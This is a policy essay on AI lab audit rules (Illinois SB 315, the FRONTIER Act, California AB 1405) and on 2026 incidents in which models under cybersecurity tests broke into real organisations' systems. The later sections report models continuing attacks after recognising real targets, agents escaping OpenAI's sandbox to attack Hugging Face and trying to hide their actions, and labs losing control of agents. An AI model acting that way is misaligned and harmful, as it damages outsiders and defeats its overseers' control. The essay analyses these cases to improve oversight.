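The number of control weaknesses that companies disclose is an unreliable measure of the effect of a law like Sarbanes-Oxley, because it can rise when controls get worse or when someone looks harder. Levine describes the same problem in workplace safety. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large manufacturing plants for keeping poor injury records, and the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled because the plants had started to write down more of their injuries. Levine and his co-authors used insurance claims instead, because an inspection doesn't change a firm's incentive to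 record those. Spending on internal controls is also an unreliable measure, since a company can spend heavily on documents for its auditor without checking anything more carefully. Neither measure would show whether managers became more or less careful after Sarbanes-Oxley.

Research on double-checking has a related problem, because second inspections can serve different purposes. If the second inspector quietly corrects what the first one missed, the first has a reason to relax, which is the shirking that Sagan described among guards. But the first has a reason to be more careful if the second inspection exposes those mistakes.

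The Gujarat trial provides a small piece of evidence that a second inspection might improve the first by exposing its mistakes. Near the end of the trial, the researchers extended the repeat measurements to some plants outside the reform without telling the auditors in advance. Audit firms that had recently had a client checked then reported more accurately at plants outside the reform. Their reports on plants in the reform, where they had expected checks from the start, did not change. The paper calls this evidence tentative, and it concerns the auditors' accuracy rather than the plants' effort.

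The distinction should also matter when the second inspector is a machine. An automated filter that blocks dangerous answers might tempt a lab's testers to search less carefully for them. A system that recorded each dangerous answer the testers missed and showed the list to their manager would tempt them less.

Comparisons between whole industries don't settle the matter either. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine audit regimes, including those for civil aviation, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It found that government bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are more critical and a few companies dominate the market. It did not directly measure how well the regimes worked, so it can't show whether companies under stricter audits took more or less care.

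### How much outsiders could check at AI labs

For most of the history of frontier AI, labs had few outside checks to rely on. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that evaluators widely believed to be close to the labs had little access to models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but appeared to have had no special access since. The post identified only one recent case of a lab giving evaluators access before release. Google DeepMind had shared its Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the British government's AI Safety Institute, but the models had their safety training in place and the groups could not modify them. Failing to get dangerous help from such a model tells an evaluator little about what someone who stole the weights could do.

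That complaint is out of date but still useful. If a lab did too little safety testing in 2023, reliance on outside evaluators probably wasn't the reason, because there was so little outside evaluation to rely on.

Access has improved since then, but unevenly. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. OpenAI has also given METR the deeper access described earlier and promised it to Apollo Research. But in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments still relied on publicly available information and products. Labs that gave deeper access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

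A company that knows when it will be audited can behave well just for the audit. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledged that some might have switched on their pollution controls or run their boilers more gently when the auditor came. A lab that helps set the date and scope of an assessment could likewise concentrate its safety work on the model and risks that the evaluator will examine. The evaluator would then see a lot of safety work even if the lab did little elsewhere.

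Labs also may not have trusted outside evaluators enough to neglect their own safety work. A reader of the AI Lab Watch post reported that someone at one of the labs said outside evaluators were very slow and that the lab was far better than they were at bringing out its models' capabilities. The remark is second-hand and from an unnamed person who may have overrated their own lab, but a lab that believes its evaluators find little will not expect them to catch its mistakes.

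Outside evaluation could also displace internal work simply by taking up staff time. Anthropic said that its collaboration with METR required "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. If the engineers who help the evaluators would otherwise be testing models, the lab does less testing of its own, even if nobody there has become complacent. AI Lab Watch was sceptical that providing basic access to a model should be so hard, and the work involved may decrease as labs and evaluators gain experience.

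### Why the AI record cannot settle the question

AI Lab Watch examined evaluators' access, and Brundage and colleagues examined the wider state of outside assessment. Neither measured whether outside evaluation changed how much safety work a lab did itself, so their evidence doesn't show whether labs have cut back because of outside checks.

Much of what outsiders know about labs' safety efforts comes from the labs. Brundage and colleagues accept that many labs invest substantially in safety and security, but say outsiders still can't see most of the details. OpenAI's account of why it uses outside tests doesn't include how many hours its own staff spent on testing before and after those tests became common.

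Even an honest lab would struggle to produce a useful measure of its safety work. If a lab grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 while its safety staff grows from 100 to 150, the safety staff has grown by half, but its share of the company has fallen from 10% to 5%. The lab must also decide whether an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing safety work or improving the product. Spending on tests can fall because the lab has automated them, and it can shift from the lab's payroll to an outside contractor while the total stays the same.

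The small number of labs is a harder obstacle. The California study used 818 firms to estimate the change in injuries to within about eight percentage points either way. The same comparison on eight labs, if they varied as much as those firms did, would have a margin of error about ten times as wide on the logarithmic scale the study appears to have used. Even if outside audits caused labs to halve their safety work, a study of that size could not reliably distinguish the change from chance.

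There is also no good comparison group. Labs have mostly volunteered for outside evaluation, and those that volunteer may have been more careful from the start. Levine gave Congress an example of how misleading this can be. Members of the federal regulator's voluntary safety programme have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries, but firms need a below-average injury rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some firms will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and because only those can join, the members will appear to have improved.

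Comparing one lab with its own past avoids this problem, but much else changed at the same time. Between 2024 and 2026, models became far more capable, competition put pressure on release dates, Illinois passed its audit law, and AI agents harmed outsiders during labs' own tests. A lab that does more testing in 2027 than it did in 2025 may be responding to an auditor or to fear of another incident, while one that does less may be responding to a rival's next release.

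A better study could use a lottery within a single lab. Suppose the lab divides its safety testing into 20 areas, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Before each release, an outside auditor randomly picks ten areas for independent evaluation and tells the lab which ones. The auditor then uses the lab's internal records, rather than the lab's summary, to compare the staff hours and computing time the lab devotes to the chosen areas and to the other ten. Five releases would yield 100 observations, though these would be less informative than 100 from separate companies.

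If the lab consistently did less work in the areas that the outsiders covered, that would be direct evidence of displacement. But the lab might have moved the effort to areas that nobody else was checking, which could be a sensible use of its staff, so the auditor would also need to record the lab's total work. The lottery would miss any loss of care that affected all 20 areas equally, just as the workplace studies missed the effect of a threat that every employer faced.

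Whoever runs such a study would need the power to decide what outsiders check. Gujarat's regulator could stop plants from choosing their own auditors, and the federal safety regulator could send inspectors to sites chosen by lottery. Under a voluntary arrangement, a lab would have to agree to the lottery and let the auditor publish a result that might embarrass it.

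## Which audit rules keep a lab responsible for its own safety work?

Nobody has measured whether audits displace safety work at AI labs, so lawmakers have to judge audit rules by the incentives they create. A lab has most reason to keep up its own safety work if the auditor examines that work and the lab pays heavily for doing it badly. Illinois has enacted a law requiring this kind of audit, but its fines are small. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. But neither the Illinois law nor the bill requires a lab to finish its own risk assessment before the auditor starts, or an executive to sign for that assessment.

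### What the current rules require

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier labs when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but labs don't have to hire an auditor until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

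The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers labs with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so a cyberattack that cost its victims $50 million would fall outside the definition. Every year, an outside auditor reports whether the lab has substantially complied with these rules.

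California regulates the auditors instead. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), but it doesn't require any lab to have an audit. From 2029, anyone who audits the controls an AI company needs in order to comply with state law must register with a state agency, which will also take reports of misconduct.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the central role to the company's board. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and report the results to the board. They can choose insiders or outsiders to do the checking, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

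In September 2026, six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor might be embarrassed but would not be fined.

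The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925, would create two kinds of audit. A lab's finances over the previous three years would determine which kind it needs.

| Lab | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Required audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with the lab's own framework |
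| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment at least every six months of whether the lab's precautions are adequate |

A lab must meet both financial thresholds to enter a tier. A lab that spent $20 billion but earned $4 billion would not face the six-monthly assessment, even if its models were as dangerous as those of richer labs. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

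Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would carry out the six-monthly assessments. These would be private auditors licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The requirement would begin a year after the first licensed IVO has the capacity to take on a client, so it could be delayed indefinitely if no auditor qualifies. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to DLA Piper (2026).

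The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* makes clear that the bill would also prevent states from imposing their own audit duties on labs, and that its sponsors had SB 315 in mind. Some companies might then escape audits. A lab with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under the Illinois law but not the federal one. SB 315, by contrast, lets a lab satisfy the state by complying with a federal law that the state has designated, but only if the federal audit requirements are equivalent or stricter, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

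### Auditing the lab's controls as well as its models

An audit of internal controls checks whether the lab did its own testing, so it can't replace that testing, as it might if the auditor searched for flaws itself. For example, the auditor might take a lab's last five releases and check whether the lab finished testing if each model would help with cyberattacks before releasing it, who read the results, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release. A lab that had cut its testing would do badly on the audit even if its models happened to be safe.

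SB 315 requires a "detailed assessment" of the lab's internal controls, including whether the lab has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended.

An audit can work as intended and still achieve little, because the lab writes the framework it is audited against. For example, a lab that promises ten hours of testing and does ten hours has complied. A lab that promises more has more ways to fail, and Illinois can fine it for breaking its promises. Brundage and colleagues saw this weakness in audits that only verify claims.

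The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework and having the IVO judge whether the lab's precautions are adequate, as well as whether the lab follows them. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is hard to apply because an IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree, and the lab could then hire the more lenient one.

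Auditing controls doesn't make it unnecessary to test models. Gomez and colleagues compare audits at three levels:

- Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but their results go out of date quickly and they need scarce specialists.
- Audits of the systems around the model, such as monitoring and access controls, show whether safeguards work in daily use.
- Audits of governance are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they don't directly constrain the technology.

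These ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, but they support combining the levels. If an auditor tests a model and finds a flaw, the lab's records can show whether its own testers never looked for the flaw, looked and missed it, or found it and were overruled, and each of those failures needs a different remedy.

The auditor also needs enough access to tell them apart. SB 315 entitles the auditor to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job but doesn't mention staff interviews. The FRONTIER Act also lists personnel and systems. This difference could matter a lot, because Brundage and colleagues include interviews across the staff in AAL-2, the lowest level at which they expect an auditor to detect negligence and sloppiness.

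### Making the lab answer first

A lab that sees the auditor's results before it finishes its own assessment can copy them. To prevent this, a rule could require the lab to complete and date its assessment before the auditor begins. Any problem the auditor then found that was missing from the lab's assessment would count as the lab's failure.

This order would also allow the auditor to estimate how good the lab's testing is. Suppose the lab lists 12 serious flaws and the auditor independently finds eight, six of which are on the lab's list. The lab's estimated detection rate is then six out of eight, or 75%. If its 12 flaws are 75% of the total, there are about 16. The lab and the auditor have found 14 between them, so about two remain undiscovered. The estimate is too optimistic if both use similar tests and so miss the same flaws. But a lab whose estimated rate fell from 75% to 40% after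 audits began would need to explain the drop.

Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act sets this order. Both require labs to publish information about their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, and to disclose how much outsiders were involved. Neither requires the lab to do a minimum share of the work itself, so a lab could hand most of the testing to outside evaluators, say so in its report, and still comply.

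The laws' audit provisions also require sign-off from the auditor but not from the lab's chief executive, and both matter. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the audit report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a senior person at the IVO would certify that the assessment is accurate and free of conflicts of interest. American financial law is stricter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports, even though outside auditors also examine the annual accounts.

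An equivalent rule for labs would have an executive certify, before the auditor reports, that the lab has finished its own assessment and considers the risk acceptable. An executive who signs after a clean audit can claim to have relied on the auditor's conclusion. SB 315 already prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab could try to use a favourable audit to show that its statement was reasonable.

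Personal certification may lead a nervous executive to demand more paperwork from the safety team instead of more testing, so the auditor would have to check the evidence the executive relied on when signing.

### What happens after a finding

In the model above, a finding makes a lab more careful only if it costs more than the lab expects to pay for an accident, and the lab needs a reason to fix the flaw. The FRONTIER Act addresses this mainly with deadlines that start when the IVO delivers its report.

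| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO sends its report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| By day 14 | The lab tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the lab's actions are adequate |
| By day 30 | The lab sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

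The government receives the report on the same day as the lab, so the lab has less opportunity to soften it. But OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. The bill's yearly compliance audit gives the government less protection, because the lab receives that report first and then passes it on.

The deadlines are shorter if new information undermines an earlier report. The IVO must report the change within seven days. The lab then has 21 days from receiving that report to send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion of that response. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

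Such updates matter because labs release major models more often than regular audits take place. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that labs make major releases about every 110 days. At that rate, about three releases would fall between yearly audits, and one or two between six-monthly assessments. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a significant change to a model.

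However, the bill only requires a lab to answer the IVO's recommendations, with no general duty to follow them. A lab could reply on day 14 that it planned to do very little. The IVO would call that inadequate, and the government would know by day 30, but unless the danger was imminent, the next step would depend on regulations that don't exist yet. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and an assessment's power to make a lab act would depend largely on those rules.

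The fines have a similar limitation. Under this part of the bill, a lab can be fined for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or misleading the government. A lab that admits to a flaw on time owes nothing for the flaw itself, unless the flaw also breaches its framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, more than the $300 million threshold in the earlier example.

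Illinois relies on publicity and much smaller fines. A lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, but it doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, bad publicity would probably cost more than the fine.

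An auditor's recommendations can replace the lab's own safety work. If the auditor designs the repair, the lab's engineers only have to carry it out, and at the next audit the auditor evaluates its own design. AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating controls they materially designed, but it also requires them to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. It's unclear how detailed that advice can be before it counts as design. It would be safer for the auditor to describe the problem and the lab to propose the solution. The FRONTIER Act's 14-day reply could work this way, but by then the IVO has already recommended corrective actions.

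### Auditors inside the lab

Unlike outside auditors, who visit, an internal audit team is at the lab all year. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that labs should have such a team. It would check whether the lab's risk management works and report directly to the board, so that the executives whose work it examined could not simply suppress its findings.

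Schuett places internal audit in a standard scheme called the Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who build and release the product, and they have the main responsibility for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance and security, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. Internal audit is the third line. It stays out of daily operations and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Outside auditors provide a further check.

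The arrangement helps guard against neglect because it keeps the people who build the model responsible for its safety. An internal audit team could also keep records that outsiders lack, such as how many hours the lab spent on testing before and after an outside auditor arrived. Schuett expects such a team to find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers someone to talk to. SB 315 doesn't require an internal audit team, but it does require large labs to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and to share those reports with directors at least every three months.

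Schuett also describes three limits of internal audit: it slows the company down, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Capture seems the most serious limit at a lab with a powerful founder and a weak board, because a team that reports to the board is only as independent as the board. The reliance on auditors' judgment is also a severe limit in a field with few established practices to compare against.

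The evidence from other industries is encouraging but weak. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good internal auditors in the first place. None of the studies concerns frontier AI.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that an employee of the lab lead the team and bring in outside specialists. The leader could see the most sensitive information, such as details of the lab's security, while the specialists saw only what their task required. The lab would avoid sharing its secrets with several outside firms, and the specialists would bring skills and some independence that the lab's own staff lacked. But an internal team can also tempt the first line to relax, unless the team exposes what the engineers missed.

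### Who decides what counts as a good audit

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for accounting, but frontier AI auditing barely has any. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that publishing more standards won't be enough and could do harm, because inconsistent standards would multiply and go out of date. It proposes a permanent board to develop audit methods and update them as the technology changes, and compares this board with institutions in fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and accounting. It also argues that auditors should examine the whole development process, not only the finished product.

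A standards board would make it harder for labs to shop around for an easy audit, because every auditor would have to meet the same minimum standards. It would also help an auditor resist pressure from a client, since the auditor could cite a rule instead of defending a personal judgement.

But a board might set standards too early in a young field. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work at labs or depend on them for access, so the board could write the labs' existing habits into the standard. A lab can also learn from a detailed public standard exactly which tests it must pass and which work it can drop without failing. The board could reduce that risk by publishing general requirements, keeping some tests secret, and changing those tests often.

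Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each IVO would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a licence. This would leave more room for experiment, and good methods could spread faster, as long as labs didn't choose the IVOs that found the fewest problems. A California bill, SB 813, instead included a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to a State Assembly analysis.

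### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, labs hire their own auditors. SB 315 prohibits the lab and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bans any payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules for its yearly compliance audit. For IVOs, it requires proof of independence from the AI industry and leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary.

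Even when its fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor that charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for five more years has $5 million at stake when it words a finding. Neither text stops a lab from replacing its auditor after a critical report. The Gujarat reform made auditors far more honest. Among other changes, it stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

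AB 1405 restricts personal conflicts more than commercial ones. An auditor can't assign staff to a lab's audit if they had a significant role in the work being audited while at the lab in the previous 12 months. Staff also can't seek or accept a job with the lab while they take part in the audit. An earlier version extended the job ban for a year after the audit, but the final law dropped that, so someone who writes a favorable report can join the lab soon after the audit ends.

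The case for letting labs choose their auditors rests on licensing and reputation. An IVO that approved dangerous models could lose its licence and with it the whole business, which should matter more than one client's fees. An auditor known to be lenient would also be of little use to a lab that wanted to convince insurers or customers that its models are safe. Labs also have legitimate reasons to care who examines them. AI auditors are less interchangeable than environmental auditors in Gujarat, most of whom could take the same pollution readings. An expert in cyberattacks may be the wrong person to test whether a model deceives its developers, and a careless auditor could leak the lab's secrets.

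Reputation works best as a check on auditors when mistakes come to light quickly. A lenient auditor of catastrophic risks might go for years without an accident at any lab it audits, and outsiders would see only redacted reports. Labs would see more, and some might prefer an auditor known for leniency. Licensing doesn't depend on the labs' preferences, but a regulator may hesitate to close one of only three or four qualified firms. The FRONTIER Act seems to have been written with some of these problems in mind, since the bill requires a yearly report to Congress on the market for IVOs and on threats to their independence.

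A compromise could use the labs' knowledge of who is qualified without giving them the final say. A lab might nominate three auditors, and the regulator would pick one for a fixed term and pay it from a fee on all labs. The lab could object to an auditor that posed a security risk or lacked expertise, but it could not dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome finding.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary order a repeat of an earlier assessment to see whether its results can be reproduced, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the bill makes repeat assessments optional and doesn't require a different IVO to do them. If a different IVO repeated a random selection of assessments every year, a lenient auditor would run a real risk of being exposed even if no catastrophe occurred.

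## Who took responsibility when AI tests harmed outsiders in 2026?

Audit rules can divide duties between a lab and an outsider, but after an accident the two may disagree about who should have prevented it. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. One firm, Irregular, supplied the environment for all these tests and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Meta blamed Irregular, Anthropic described a misunderstanding and took charge of the fixes, and Irregular admitted an error but gave few details. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a separate test that OpenAI ran itself. That breach led to at least two lawsuits and to investigations by outside researchers.

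### One testing firm, four labs

Irregular is a security company in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees and roughly $80 million in venture capital, according to *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* in The Indian Express. In a typical test, a model is told to attack a target inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, often without an internet connection. Irregular scores the attack and recommends safeguards, which makes it an outside evaluator rather than an auditor.

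Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) explains that labs switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests to measure its full ability. The sandbox is then the main protection for outsiders. The table compares the tests that involved Irregular with the one OpenAI ran alone.

| Test | Who set it up | Outsiders affected | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Irregular supplied the environment; Anthropic wrote the instructions | Three organisations | A misunderstanding with Irregular, which both companies failed to notice |
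| OpenAI with Irregular | Irregular supplied the environment and the fictional target | One website | A misconfigured environment, after a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Meta | Irregular supplied the environment | One company | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google, May | Irregular ran the test | Three companies | Google confirmed the breaches in September |
| OpenAI alone, July | OpenAI ran the test in its own environment | Hugging Face | The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw |

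### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, is the fullest statement from any of Irregular's clients. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online, so the models mistook real organisations for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

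Irregular's environment was open to the internet, but Anthropic also reports mistakes of its own. Its instructions didn't limit where the models could search. It ran the models without the filters that customers' versions have, and it says those filters would have blocked the attacks. Neither company properly checked the internet connections beforehand or watched the tests closely enough to catch the problem. Several precautions could each have prevented the harm or made it less likely, and Anthropic could have taken some of them itself.

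The models' behaviour makes it harder to divide the blame. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while another stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended. This description affects how much of the blame Anthropic bears, because Irregular shares responsibility for the test environment but Anthropic alone trained the models.

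Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With the words "as if", it promised repairs without admitting sole fault. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them when it published its account. Neither had detected the breach. Anthropic said it was helping them repair the damage, but its account doesn't mention compensation.

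The incidents led Anthropic to do more safety work of its own. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and promised stricter checks on outside testing firms. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also reports a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. By November, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic said it had temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and was monitoring its remaining web-search tests in real time. These changes show that Anthropic could have supervised the tests more closely, but not how much it had relied on Irregular before the accident.

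### Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta blamed Irregular more directly. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), its spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given the model internet access. The News reported that Meta was also investigating the incident.

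Even if Meta was right about the cause, it had chosen Irregular and supplied the model. Two days after Meta's statement, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked in a letter who at Meta could approve a test with reduced safeguards, whether Meta's staff had watched this one in real time, and when the company had told the victim (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and requested answers by 7 September. Her questions imply that a lab must supervise the firms that test its models.

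OpenAI's explanation of its test with Irregular was similar to Anthropic's. The model had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. OpenAI attributed this to a misconfigured environment and said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the systems online while the model treated the test as a simulation.

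Google was the last of the four labs to confirm its incidents. On 18 September, it acknowledged that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said that all four labs' breaches came from the same issue and that it had told the labs about it in late July. If so, Google knew for about seven weeks before confirming the breaches publicly, though it may have contacted the victims privately during that time.

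Constantin argues that the incidents look more like poor management of one supplier than like four labs losing control of their models. Constantin is largely right about the cause. The misconfiguration was also a common-mode error of the kind Sagan described, because the four labs had separate safety teams but all depended on Irregular to keep its tests offline. The labs still share responsibility with Irregular, since each could have checked the connection itself.

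### How Irregular answered

In early August, Irregular called the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether other clients had been affected. If it had told all four labs about the issue in late July, it already knew Google was affected. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but withholding this left the public with an incomplete count of the affected labs.

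Later that month, Irregular published findings from its own investigation. It did not say how many incidents there were, and it counted the public cases as one because the activity came from "a single evaluation scenario", according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Anthropic, however, said each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a common cause can still be separate. The distinction could matter in court, where each breached organisation might have its own claim.

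Irregular also gave three explanations for why its fictional target shared a name with a real website. It cited human oversight, said the site was not widely known, and noted that someone can register a matching name after a test is designed. Woodward pointed out that these imply different causes. An oversight suggests carelessness, but a name registered later could cause the same problem for even a careful firm. Irregular didn't say which explanation applied.

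Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, accepted that his company had made an error, but at first he also told reporters that the models had compounded the problem by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that in November he attributed the breaches to human error and time pressure, and blamed the configuration, not models subverting safeguards. He added that the company had solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened". Anthropic's first incidents occurred in April, but Anthropic did not find them until July, so he must have meant the day they were discovered.

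It is less clear what Irregular told the breached organisations. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says the firm notified "affected parties", which could mean its customers, the breached organisations or both. According to The Record, Irregular's August findings did not mention whether it had told the breached organisations. The findings reported no evidence of a breach of customers' systems, but those customers were the labs.

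The UK AI Security Institute was more open about its own tests. In August, it reported that models had taken unsanctioned actions online during tests with internet access. It named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review. The institute said it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected. Openness may be easier for the institute because it is a government body with no paying clients to protect.

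### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI operated the sandbox itself, so it had no outside evaluator to blame. Hugging Face's security staff noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI said it had noticed too. About 700 AI agents took part and tried to hide their actions, according to reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, described in ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

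The public could compare these outside reports with OpenAI's own account. Anthropic announced in July that it was discussing an independent review with METR, including access to all the transcripts. But Anthropic's July disclosure and Irregular's August findings came from companies that had helped cause the accidents, which makes it harder to judge what the "misunderstanding" was.

The Hugging Face case also weakens an argument that reliance on outside testing caused the other breaches, because OpenAI's containment failed in a test that involved no contractor. Anthropic's failure to check Irregular's connections could still be a sign that it relied too much on a contractor. In their accounts, the labs don't compare how closely they supervised their own tests and Irregular's, so the accounts can't show whether outside testing displaced internal work. The incidents also can't show that audits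 led labs to cut back on their own safety work, since none of these tests was an audit of the lab.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argue that the public knew about the breaches only because the labs chose to disclose them. They conclude that Congress should pass the FRONTIER Act and create licensed independent verifiers. Their argument is stronger for compulsory disclosure than for outside testing in general, because Irregular was an independent specialist and its mistake also went undetected for months. A licensed verifier would help prevent a repeat only if it also checked how labs and their contractors contain dangerous tests.

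### The lawsuits against OpenAI

At the end of September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. LASST alleges that OpenAI turned off safeguards and then supervised the models too loosely, and that it violated California's anti-hacking law and Unfair Competition Law, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. LASST says it was harmed too, because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the attack. It wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

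California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

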